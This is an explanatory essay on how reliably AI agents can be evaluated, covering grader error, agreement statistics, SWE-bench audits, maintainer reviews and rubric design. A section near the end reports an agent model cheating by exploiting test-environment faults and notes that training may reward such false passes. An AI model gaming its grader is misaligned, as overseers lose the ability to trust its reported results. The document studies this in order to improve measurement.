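# Which work AI agents can be reliably evaluated on, and where human judgement remains necessary

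## What it means to evaluate an agent reliably

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over several steps, using tools such as a terminal, a browser or a database. Most current agents consist of a language model and a layer of software, the harness, which passes the model's requests to the tools and returns the results. Companies use agents to answer customers, repair code and search records. Evaluating an agent means giving it a task and deciding, by a procedure fixed beforehand, whether the result is good enough. How reliable that decision is depends heavily on the task. A program can check whether software runs, but judging whether a report is clear takes a reader with some criteria in mind. If a board asks which market to enter, competent people may disagree about what would make an answer good.

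### An agent looks for the cause of an outage

Suppose an online shop's website stops responding at two in the afternoon and an engineer asks an agent why. The task consists of that question, the systems the agent may inspect, and the standard its answer has to meet. The agent reads the server logs, queries a database, looks up what the team released that day, and reports that a configuration change at 13:52 cut the number of permitted database connections from 100 to 10. This report is the final output. The record of steps, which many papers call a transcript or a trajectory, contains every model call, command and result that came before it.

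An agent's final output may not match what happened. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, gives the example of an agent that ends a conversation by saying it has booked a flight. An evaluator needs to check whether the airline's database contains the reservation. A final output can also be right for bad reasons. An agent that blamed the latest change without opening the logs, because it assumed that recent changes cause most outages, would have written the same report about the shop's website. It would have been wrong the next time a full disk caused an outage.

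In *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems*, Gritta, Paul and colleagues (2026) wrote checklists of required steps for 20 research questions and had a language model compare agents' records with the checklists. Some agents took an answer from a picture's caption instead of analysing the picture, or wrote as if they had run code when they had not. On a question about Formula 1 results, an agent built on GPT-4.1 gave the right answer and scored 84 out of 100 for following the prescribed steps, while an agent built on the smaller GPT-4.1-mini scored 97 but gave the wrong answer. The study is small and its models are old, but these two results show that the final output and the record of steps carry different information.

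### Graders and ground truth

A grader is whatever decides whether the work is good enough: a program, a model or a person. For the outage, a program could compare the cause the agent named with the cause in the engineers' incident file. If the agent had been asked for a repair, the program could run unit tests, which are short checks that code behaves as required. A language model (a "model judge") could grade the agent's report against a rubric, a written list of criteria, or a site engineer could read the report. In Anthropic's account, programs are fast, cheap and repeatable, but brittle when a valid answer takes an unexpected form. Model judges handle free text better, but their verdicts vary and need to be calibrated against human verdicts. Human graders set the standard, but they are slow and fairly expensive.

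All of these graders can reject correct work (a false fail) or accept incorrect work (a false pass). For example, a program that searches for the words "connection limit" will reject a correct report that says "pool size" instead, and a model judge may accept a fluent report about the wrong configuration change.

The cause in the incident file serves as ground truth, a term that covers both the answer treated as correct for scoring and the procedure that established it. The procedure here is fairly strong, because the engineers reversed the 13:52 change and watched the site recover, but in other evaluations it is often weaker. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a set of simulated customer-service tasks. A language model plays the customer, the agent looks up and changes records under a written company policy, and a program compares the final database with the one the designers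 expected. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) dropped 24 of the benchmark's 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. Agents' measured accuracy was markedly higher on the remaining 26. The agents also appeared less overconfident, because an agent that is sure of a correct answer looks overconfident when a faulty key marks it wrong.

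### Succeeding every time

People use "reliable" to describe an agent that succeeds every time, a measurement that gives the same result when repeated, or a measurement that is worth believing. These properties are independent enough that using one word for all three causes confusion. Measurement theory uses "reliability" for repeatability and "validity" for how well a score reflects the quality it is meant to measure. The agent's consistency is separate from both and is the easiest of the three to quantify.

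If an agent succeeds at a task with probability $p$ on each run, and the runs are independent, it succeeds in all of $k$ runs with probability $p^k$. At 90% per run, the chance of eight successes in a row is $0.9^8$, or about 43%. Yao and colleagues named a benchmark score pass^k, which is the chance that all $k$ runs of a task succeed, averaged over tasks. If an agent has succeeded in $c$ of $n$ runs of a task, they estimate that chance as $\binom{c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$, the share of possible $k$-run selections that contain no failure.

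The formula $p^k$ applies to each task separately, not to the average score across tasks. An agent that always solves half the tasks and never solves the others scores 50% whether it must succeed on one run or on all eight. GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, succeeded on about 61% of the retail tasks on a single try. If it had been equally likely to solve every task, it would have scored about 2% over eight runs (0.61 to the eighth power), but Yao and colleagues measured about 25%. The model must have been reliable on some tasks and have succeeded only sometimes or failed nearly always on others, which the 61% average does not show.

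Pass@k is the chance of at least one success in $k$ runs, while pass^k is the chance that all $k$ succeed. With a 50% chance of success per run and eight runs, pass@k is above 99% and pass^k is about 0.4%. Which one is relevant depends on whether failures can be discarded. A programmer who can try eight candidate repairs and keep the one that works can rely on pass@k. For refunds, pass^k is more relevant, because a customer whose refund goes wrong gets no benefit from the seven runs in which it would have gone right.

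Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, ranging from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, five times per task on the cleaned airline tasks and a set of general research questions. For each task they computed $(2\hat p - 1)^2$, where $\hat p$ is the observed success rate. The result is 1 when the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 when it succeeds half the time. They wanted to measure consistency separately from accuracy, so an agent that fails every time still counts as perfectly consistent. Consistency was low for all the models, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones. Two years of large gains in accuracy had brought only small gains in their overall reliability score, which also counts robustness to rephrased instructions and well-judged confidence. Whether this matters for the outage depends on what the agent is allowed to do. An engineer can work with an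 assistant that finds the cause nine times in ten, but would probably not let it restart servers unattended.

### Graders that agree with each other

A measurement is reliable if repeated gradings of the same work give the same result, whether one grader reads the work twice or two graders read it once each. The obvious statistic is the percentage of cases in which the verdicts match. It flatters graders whenever most of the work passes, because two people who both say "pass" nearly all the time will match nearly all the time without looking. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

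$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

Suppose two engineers grade the same 100 diagnoses. Both pass 75, both fail 15, and each passes 5 that the other fails, so they agree on 90 and each passes 80. Two graders who each passed 80% at random would both pass $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$ of the diagnoses and both fail $0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.04$, so chance agreement is 0.68. Kappa is then $(0.90 - 0.68)/(1 - 0.68)$, or about 0.69, which means the engineers achieved 69% of the possible agreement beyond chance. If each engineer instead passes 95, with 90 passes in common and no shared fails, they still agree on 90 of 100, but chance agreement rises to 0.905 and kappa falls slightly below zero.

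In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), Im and a colleague independently labelled 120 customer-service episodes. They agreed 84.2% of the time on whether the agent had handled the request correctly (kappa 0.686), but at first 65% of the time on whether it had complied with company policy. They then agreed on a clearer criterion for compliance and graded it again. Raw agreement rose to 74.2%, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, stayed at 0.306 because both graders now answered "compliant" more often, making chance agreement more likely. None of the study's four automatic graders did better than a rule that answered "compliant" for every episode, which would have matched the final labels about 69% of the time.

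Kappa in this form suits two fixed graders who sort every item into categories; panels with changing members, or scores on a scale, need related statistics. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) surveyed 55 papers on agent evaluation and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected agreement. The papers were hand-picked, so the proportion may not hold for the whole field. Caban also objects to the customary labels for kappa values, under which 0.69 counts as "substantial". The labels come from behavioural science, and whether 0.69 is good enough depends on the consequences of the verdict.

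### A score that repeats and measures the wrong thing

Graders can agree perfectly and still be wrong. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested an agent that returned nothing on the airline tasks of τ-bench. It passed 38% of them, slightly more than an agent built on GPT-4o. Some of the simulated customers ask for things that the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The right response leaves the database unchanged, and so does doing nothing, so the empty agent passes. It would score 38% on every run, with a kappa of 1 between any two gradings. That score precisely measures how many tasks call for an unchanged database, but it is worthless as a measure of skill at serving airline customers, because the agent cannot read a ticket rule.

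Im's study contains a less artificial case, with a model judge in place of the program. An agent cancels a reservation that the policy does not allow it to cancel, the conversation ends pleasantly, and the judge passes it. Over 2,160 episodes, Im found that the judge repeated its own verdict 98.2% of the time but agreed with the comparison of databases only 56.2% of the time. That gap alone does not show which grader was at fault, but human labels show that it was more often the judge. Im estimates that the judge wrongly passed the handling of the request in about 40% of all episodes, compared with 7% for the program. The judge also passed all 11 forbidden changes that the annotators confirmed. That is a small sample, and Im was one of the two annotators, but a test of repeatability would not catch a judge that consistently leans towards "pass".

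Benchmark designers therefore have to supply evidence of validity separately, and many do not. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that only 53.4% came with any evidence that the score reflected the ability in the benchmark's name. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### Poor performance and unmeasurable performance

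After the outage, the shop's directors ask the agent whether they should leave their hosting company. Finding the cause was routine diagnosis, because outages recur and engineers can confirm a cause by reversing a change. Deciding whether to switch hosts requires strategic judgement. The results will take years to arrive, the shop will face such a choice only a few times, nobody will see how the rejected option would have turned out, and the directors may disagree about how much money a more dependable site is worth.

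The claim to be tested is that evaluation works for tasks with checkable outputs, like the diagnosis, and fails for strategic judgement, like the choice of host. This claim is about whether the quality of agents' work can be measured, so it would stand even if agents gave excellent advice on hosting, provided nobody could establish that the advice was excellent. A sound procedure for judging that advice would prove the claim false, even if it showed that every agent's advice was terrible.

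A low score can mean that an agent does a task badly or that the evaluation fails to measure how well the agent does it. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers. A researcher at Anthropic then found that the grader was rejecting "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some results were impossible to reproduce exactly. With those faults corrected and a less restrictive harness, the model scored 95%. If a leading model fails a task in every one of many attempts, Anthropic now treats the task as probably broken. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, also warn that a failure may come from an ambiguous task or a broken harness rather than a lack of ability. The UK's AI Security Institute reads records of agents' steps alongside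 pass rates, partly because bugs can make an agent look weaker than it is.

Those faults can be fixed, since anyone who reads the record can see that 96.12 was a fair answer. Disagreement about what makes a good answer is harder to fix. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated AI responses on mental health, and only about 27% of the variation in their ratings reflected differences between the responses. The rest was disagreement and error. Agreement was worst on boundaries and ethical disclaimers, where safety is most directly at stake. The raters held different views of what an AI system should take on at all, so when one scored high, others systematically scored low. It isn't clear that more careful reading would bring their ratings closer together. If three directors rate the agent's hosting advice 2, 5 and 9 out of 10, the average of 5.3 may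 reflect only that they want different things from a host, not that the agent is a mediocre strategist.

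## Tasks a machine can check, and what a passed check shows

Solving a sudoku takes many attempts, but anyone can confirm a finished grid by checking that no row, column or box repeats a digit. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), by the AI researcher Jason Wei, uses puzzles like this to introduce tasks that are much easier to check than to do. Many tasks lack this advantage. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. Sometimes checking takes longer than doing the task. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

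Preparation can make a task easier to check. A competition problem is trivial to grade with an answer key, and code is quick to grade once somebody has written thorough tests. But the preparation takes work, and a mistake in it affects every later grade, as the wrong answer keys in τ-bench did.

Wei gives five conditions for a task to be easy to verify:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
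2. A check takes a few seconds.
3. Many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
4. The result of the check tracks the quality of the solution as closely as possible.
5. The check can rank solutions from better to worse.

Wei wrote these conditions with training in mind. His "verifier's law" is that the more verifiable a task is, the easier it is to train an AI system on it. For evaluation, some of the conditions matter more than others. A check that takes six months may still be right, so slow checks, or checks that can't be run at scale, mostly limit how much work an evaluator can grade. If people disagree about what a good solution is, or the check tracks something other than quality, making the check faster does not help. Wei also predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. If he is right, agents will improve fastest on the work that programs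 can grade, and scores on that work will overstate how good agents are at everything else.

### From a formal proof to a lawsuit

A formal proof comes closest to meeting all of Wei's conditions. A mathematician or an agent writes a theorem and its proof in the language of a proof assistant such as Lean, and a program checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. The program does not rank proofs, but it almost never accepts an invalid one. A person still has to check that the formal theorem matches what the mathematician meant, because the program will accept a valid proof of an easier claim, such as one that covers only positive numbers when the mathematician meant all numbers.

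Unit tests for a bug fix are weaker because they check only some inputs. Suppose the agent that diagnosed the online shop's outage also writes a fix that should make the site reject any limit below 50 database connections. An engineer's test checks that the site rejects a limit of 10. Code that rejects only 10 passes this test but still allows a limit of 12. If the test also requires a specific error message that nobody mentioned to the agent, it fails correct code that words the message differently. The engineer can add tests, but no finite set covers everything the site might have to do.

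Reconciling a spreadsheet means comparing two records of the same transactions, such as a shop's ledger and its bank statement. A program can confirm that the totals match, but they also match when two £500 errors cancel out or when a line called "adjustment" fills the gap. Matching the records line by line catches both problems, but it doesn't catch a payment to the wrong supplier that appears in both records, because it only checks whether they agree.

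Legal work covers most of this scale, even within a single contract dispute. A program can list the capitalised terms that a contract uses but never defines, and the definitions it never uses. This check is quick and lawyers would rarely dispute the result, but the program cannot decide whether the definition of "Confidential Information" covers what the client wants to protect. If an agent drafts a clause that limits liability, a program can confirm that the clause names a maximum sum and refers to sections that exist. The quality of the clause, however, depends on how an opposing lawyer might read it in an unforeseen dispute. Checking the clause may well be harder than drafting it, because the drafter needs only one wording, while the checker has to look for the most damaging way to read it. Lawyers could agree on some of the faults in a draft and put them in a rubric.

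Like the shop's choice of host, the decision to settle or go to trial fails Wei's first condition, because clients want different things from a lawsuit and their lawyers disagree about how to get them. Even the outcome is a poor guide to whether the decision was good, since a client can decide badly and still win. It therefore makes more sense to ask whether a machine can check a particular legal task, or often one property of its output, than whether it can check "legal work" as a whole.

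### Correcting a pass rate for the grader's errors

A test is an imperfect detector of correct work, much as a medical test is an imperfect detector of disease. If an evaluator knows how often the test errs in each direction, the evaluator can estimate the true success rate from the observed one. Let $\theta$ be the share of submissions that are correct, $s$ the rate at which correct work passes, and $f$ the false-pass rate, meaning the share of incorrect work that passes. The observed pass rate $p$ consists of correct work that passes and incorrect work that passes:

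$$p = s\theta + f(1-\theta)$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p - f}{s - f}$$

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula for model judges and credits it to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. Suppose an agent passes 70% of its tasks, and correct work passes 96% of the time and incorrect work 20% of the time. The true success rate is then $(0.70-0.20)/(0.96-0.20)$, or about 66%.

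At these rates, about 658 of 1,000 submissions are correct (632 pass and 26 fail) and 342 are incorrect (68 pass and 274 fail). The false-pass rate is 20% (68 of 342), but only about 10% of the passing work is incorrect (68 of 700). Studies usually report the second figure because they start from work that passed. Using it as $f$ in the formula would give the wrong answer.

The evaluator has to estimate $s$ and $f$, usually by having people check a sample by hand, and errors in those estimates carry over into the result. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when $s$ and $f$ are close together. If a grader passes 60% of correct work and 50% of incorrect work, an observed rate of 55% gives a true rate of 50%, while 57% gives 70%. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) applied the formula to a difference of 11.3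 percentage points between two test conditions. The difference shrank to 3.2 points, with an uncertainty interval from −14.6 to +19.7, so the corrected figure could not establish which condition was better. The people who check the sample also make mistakes. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that the same formula can correct for these mistakes if someone has estimated their error rates independently.

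The formula also assumes that the error rates stay the same for the work it corrects. If $s$ and $f$ were the same for two agents, correction would change their scores but not their ranking. But agents make different mistakes, and a test suite may catch one agent's mistakes and miss another's.

### How often code that passes is wrong

Much of the evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives a description of a reported problem and the project's code from before the fix. It changes the code, and a program then runs tests the agent has not seen. Some of these tests fail on the old code and pass once the problem is fixed. Others, known as regression tests, check that everything else still works. Ninety-three software developers screened the problems, with three reviewing each one. The research organisation Epoch AI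 had estimated that 5–10% of the problems contained errors, but its page *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

Estimates of how much passing code is wrong depend heavily on how thorough the second check is. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) examined repairs to small programs from programming contests, whose organisers write tests to catch incorrect solutions. Of 216 repairs that passed but differed from the reference answer, only 4 were wrong. Passing changes to larger projects are wrong more often. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of 877 passing changes on SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark runs only a selection of the developers' tests, and running all the available ones exposed 68 faulty changes, or 7.8%. The auditors also generated new tests, which showed that 260 changes behaved differently from the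 human repair. They inspected 77 of these by hand and judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, but could not decide whether the other 51, two thirds of the sample, were wrong.

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) strengthened the benchmark's tests. They targeted code that the old tests had missed, and invented plausible but faulty repairs that the new tests had to catch. The stronger tests failed 19.78% of the changes that had previously passed. The top agent's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%, and its rank fell from first to fifth. The change in rank is consistent with the old tests having missed more mistakes by some agents than by others. Some of the rejected changes may be correct, although Yu and colleagues call them incorrect. Before the main evaluation, they revised or removed new tests for 53 of the 500 problems because those tests depended on details of the human repair. Any such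 tests that they missed would fail correct code that differed in those details.

### Code that works and code that a project would accept

Maintainers, the developers who decide what goes into a project's code, want more from a change than passing tests. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, studied whether the maintainers of these projects would accept code that the benchmark counts as a success. Four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest, reviewed 296 changes that agents had written for 95 of the benchmark's problems. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed. The agents used five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

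The maintainers reviewed the changes on GitHub, much as they would a real contribution. They either accepted each change or asked for corrections and gave their main reason. They did not know whether a person or a model had written it. METR admits that the maintainers could sometimes have guessed, because AI-written code has recognisable patterns and the projects had already merged the human changes.

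To find out how strict the maintainers were, METR also had them review 47 human-written changes that their projects had merged. They accepted 68%. METR treated the shortfall as noise in human review and divided every acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%. The maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 34.9 percentage points below the test pass rate before this adjustment and 24.2 points below it afterward. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests, even allowing for noise.

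Dividing by 0.68 is the correction formula with a false-pass rate of zero, which assumes that maintainers sometimes reject good changes but never accept bad ones. If they also accepted 10% of bad changes, an observed 34% would correspond to a true rate of about 41%, so the adjustment may be generous to the agents in this respect. The 68% is also uncertain because it is based on only 47 changes, and METR's error margins don't include that uncertainty.

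Some of the rejected changes failed to solve the reported problem or broke other code, and those are false passes. Others worked, but their code was verbose or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests didn't measure. The mix of reasons differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing changes that did not do what the issue asked. Claude Opus 4 gained little in acceptance, although many more of its changes failed on code quality alone. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of Anthropic's models.

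METR does not claim to have found a limit on what agents can do, because the agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors normally revise their code after a review. Better instructions might also fix many of the quality problems. The review was somewhat artificial, since maintainers could not run the usual automated checks, and METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents. The study covers 3 of the benchmark's 12 projects and one harness, and the newest model it tested is more than a year old. Acceptance seemed to improve 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but METR calls this weak evidence. The difference falls to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when only the leading model of each period is included.

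A project's decision to merge a change is also imperfect evidence that the change works. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined coding agents' changes meant to make software faster. Of 30 that projects had merged, 18 delivered the improvement by the study's criterion, and 9 brought no significant gain or made things worse. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with a merged change also passed on the old code, so they could not have shown that the change did anything. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), which inspected 717 proposed changes by hand, found that the outcome depends partly on how the project works and on reviewers' own additions, so an agent can get credit for code that a person repaired.

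### Tests that reject correct work

While METR found the benchmark's tests too lenient by maintainers' standards, OpenAI found many of them too strict. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5% of the audited problems the tests required a particular implementation, and in 18.8% they checked for behaviour that the description did not specify. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so an agent can fix the problem and still fail every test because it picked a different name.

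OpenAI audited these problems because a model kept failing them, so the 59.4% found to be flawed is not an estimate for the whole benchmark, as Wu and colleagues also point out. The audit found about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the full 500. If the engineers judged them correctly, at least 16% of the benchmark is flawed, since the audit did not cover the other 362 problems.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks, but withdrew that advice in July. For *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI screened all 731 tasks automatically and flagged 286 for closer review. A researcher working with investigating agents judged 200 tasks broken (27.4%), while a separate group of engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). Many had overly strict tests or left out requirements that the tests enforced. Some had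 tests that covered too little, so incomplete work could pass. This was the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark according to the engineers, and in 4.1% according to the agent-assisted review.

METR's and OpenAI's findings are compatible because the two organisations examined different work. In the example of 1,000 submissions, all 68 false passes are among the 700 passes and all 26 false fails are among the 300 failures, so someone who reads only one group will find only one kind of error. METR's main analysis covered changes that had passed, while OpenAI concentrated on problems that models failed, where false fails are more common. METR assumed that the tests had failed no acceptable changes. It checked this on the 31 failing changes, which covered 27 problems, and found one problem where the tests had rejected a valid repair. Correcting for this made little difference to its result,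 although the 31 changes were not a random sample.

The two errors do not simply cancel out, and even if they did, the total score might be about right but would still credit the wrong tasks. Some passes are also suspicious because the task is broken. The best models pass 80.3% of SWE-bench Pro, so if about 30% of the tasks are broken, they must be passing some of those. Thin tests explain part of this, but memorization may explain more, because the problems and solutions are public and can appear in training data. On SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible as written. In one case the tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning contained information about it from a later version of the software. Every frontier model OpenAI probed could reproduce the human-written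 fix or the exact problem wording for at least some tasks.

The correction formula cannot fix this. VentureBeat reported in 2026 that the company Datacurve had used a model judge to check agents' work on 30 randomly chosen SWE-bench Pro tasks. By the judge's verdicts, the benchmark's tests accepted wrong work 8.5% of the time and rejected correct work 24% of the time. At those rates, even a perfect agent would score only 76%. The observed score was 80.3%, which the formula corrects to an impossible 106%, so the measured error rates do not fit the score. The judge may have been wrong, the 30 tasks may have been unusual, or the best models may know or guess what the hidden tests expect. Datacurve also has an interest in the result, because it publishes a competing benchmark, DeepSWE. Epoch AI describes that benchmark's 113 tasks as newly written, with hand-written checks of what the software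 does instead of how the agent built it. This addresses the main faults that OpenAI found, but each task requires more expert work.

### When agents exploit the scorer

The errors described so far are accidental, but an agent can also produce false passes on purpose by exploiting weaknesses in the grader. The false-pass rate then depends on the agent's behaviour as well as on the tests. Training may encourage deliberate false passes, because a model that learns from an automatic check gets the same reward for a false pass as for a true one.

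METR summarises an agent's ability as a time horizon. An agent with a one-hour horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. In the maintainer study, the horizon depended heavily on the grader. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes when tests graded its work and about 8 minutes when maintainers did, although METR warns that both figures involve extrapolation.

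In June 2026 METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, ran into a bigger problem. METR counts it as cheating when a model raises its score by exploiting faults in the test environment or by using strategies that the task forbids. It detected more cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model that it had tested with the same harness. The time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated those attempts:

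| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR's standard method is to count attempts that involved cheating as failures, which makes sense if the question is whether the agent did the task as set. This may understate ability, because a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. Discarding the attempts avoids assuming that it could not, but leaves no data for several of the longest tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. Counting them as successes treats skill at defeating the grader as skill at the work. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark scores and the general trend that the model was not significantly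 beyond the state of the art.

Cheating that METR missed counts as a success in all three figures. METR adds that the wording of the prompts and task instructions can affect how often models cheat, so the cheating rate does not depend on the model alone.

### What a pass establishes

A pass shows that this version of the work gave the expected results on the tested inputs, in the environment where the tests ran. For a valid formal proof, that is nearly everything an evaluator could want. For software, Wu and colleagues say that any broader conclusion depends on which behaviours the tests cover, whether their expected results are right, and whether they ran properly. They also distinguish tests an agent could use while working from tests held back until the end.

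That separation matters because coding agents often write tests to check their own repairs. If an agent misunderstands the problem, its tests may contain the same mistake. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment in which 22% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's repairs that passed model-written tests failed the benchmark's hidden tests, as did 33% of GPT-4o's. After the models revised their code in response to the model-written tests, more repairs passed those tests, but the share of passing repairs that failed the hidden tests rose to about 26% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 36% for GPT-4o.

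Agents find it hard to write good tests. *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) evaluated model-written tests on 619 tasks and a pool of 82,579 candidate repairs. The best configuration wrote tests that failed on the faulty program and passed on the human repair in 59% of tasks. Its tests also accepted every sampled correct repair and rejected every sampled incorrect one in only 9% of tasks. That standard is demanding, and the benchmarks' own imperfect tests determined which repairs were labelled correct or incorrect. Even so, a test that recognises the original bug and one known repair may not be able to judge a new repair.

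An evaluator who wants to rely on a pass rate therefore needs some independent review of both passed and failed work, including a check for cheating and memorized answers. Better tests can catch a repair that refuses 10 connections and allows 12. But a reader with written criteria has to judge whether the shop's engineers can understand the repair and maintain it next year.

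## How evaluation criteria are written

A rubric replaces a broad question, such as whether a repair to an online shop's code is good, with smaller statements that different graders are more likely to judge the same way. One statement might be "A comment explains why the limit is 50 connections." Someone still has to choose the statements, weight them, and decide whether work that fails the most important one can pass.

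Designers of benchmarks for paid office work have often had to make these choices. *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on the spreadsheets, slides and memos that junior investment bankers produce. *UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses small jobs that clients posted and paid for on the freelance marketplace Upwork. *FinProBench* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses documents from China's financial industry, such as research reports and compliance analyses.

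### From finished work to observable statements

Designers often start from finished work and ask practitioners what they would reject, because a flaw is easier to notice in a document than to think of in advance. They need to ask more than one practitioner. Early in the work on BankerToolBench, committees of bankers graded each other's work and agents' work without set criteria, and different bankers found very different flaws in the same deliverable. Bankers also overlook things they consider essential. In a later comparison of agents' work, many forgot to check whether a spreadsheet's key values came from formulas. Typed-in values don't update when the purchase price changes.

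The committees then had trouble agreeing on criteria, and their rubrics for similar tasks varied haphazardly. Lau and colleagues therefore gave them draft criteria from a language model, templates for common types of task, and target weights for six categories, such as technical correctness and internal consistency. The banker who wrote each task also completed it and compared the result with an agent's attempt before writing the rubric. A second banker sent the rubric back for revision until both were satisfied, and two more bankers had to accept it.

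A criterion should be specific enough for a grader to check. "The report cites a log entry for every event in its timeline" meets that standard, while a complaint such as "this report doesn't back up its claims" leaves too much to the grader. Yi and colleagues told their writers to make each criterion verifiable in less than a minute or two and to avoid words like "professional" and "high-quality". Each criterion should also cover only one thing, so that a grader never has to decide how to score work that is half right. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, credits this style for its graders' consistency. When one model judge graded the same 30 answers five times, its verdicts were unanimous on 99.2% of the items. That explanation is plausible, but the repeated grading did not include criteria that cover several things at once for comparison. Criteria can also be split too finely.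 Wang and colleagues did not break theirs down into single facts because complex financial tasks would then need rubrics of more than 1,000 items.

Some designers reuse criteria across tasks. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a benchmark of financial spreadsheets, has one rubric of 129 criteria. Some apply only to certain spreadsheets, so each task uses between 105 and 126. *FinAutoRubric* (2026) has a bank of 1,224 criteria for 200 types of financial research, and rejects conditional criteria so that every criterion fits every request of its type. With a shared rubric, evaluators can measure how accurately a grader applies each criterion, because the grader applies it to many tasks. But a shared rubric alone cannot contain the answer to a particular task, such as the earnings per share that a merger should produce.

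### A rubric for a suspicious login

At 03:12 someone logs in to an accountant's account from a country where the accountant has never worked. An agent investigates and writes a report. The security team later finds that an attacker had stolen the password and, at 03:16, created a rule that forwards the accountant's mail to an outside address. The table shows how two possible reports score on a rubric of eight criteria.

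| Criterion | Weight | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that someone other than the accountant used the account | 5 | no | yes |
| Gives the network address that the login came from | 2 | yes | yes |
| States that the account had never used this device before | 3 | yes | no |
| Reports the mail-forwarding rule created at 03:16 | 4 | yes | yes |
| Cites a log entry for every event in its timeline | 3 | yes | no |
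| Recommends ending the account's open sessions | 2 | yes | yes |
| Names at least one question that the logs cannot answer | 1 | yes | no |
| Recommends wiping the laptop before anyone copies its data | −4 | no | no |
| Points out of 20 | | 15 | 13 |

The last criterion is a penalty, because wiping the laptop could destroy evidence. If $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$, and $p_i$ is 1 when the statement is true of the report and 0 when it is not, the score is

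$$S = 100 \times \frac{\sum_i w_i p_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}$$

Only positive weights appear in the denominator, so a report that meets every requirement and avoids the penalty scores 100%. Report A scores 75% and Report B 65%. If Report B had also recommended wiping the laptop, it would have scored 45%. Wang and colleagues use this formula, and Lau and colleagues use it without penalties.

Report A is careful and well sourced, but it concludes that the accountant was travelling and set up the forwarding rule for convenience. It recommends ending the open sessions only as a precaution, so the company would close the case while the attacker still had the password.

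A veto criterion prevents this by reducing the score to zero when the report fails it. If $V$ is the set of veto criteria, the score becomes

$$S_{\text{veto}} = S \times \prod_{k \in V} p_k$$

With a veto on the verdict, Report A scores 0 and Report B keeps its 65%. A heavier weight would also change the ranking, though Report A would still score 60% at a weight of 10. If the verdict has weight $w$, Report A earns 15 of $15+w$ points and Report B earns $8+w$, so B overtakes A once $w$ exceeds 7. In a long rubric, one heavy criterion has almost no effect. If 150 criteria had an average weight of 4, failing one with a weight of 10 would lower the score by less than 2 percentage points.

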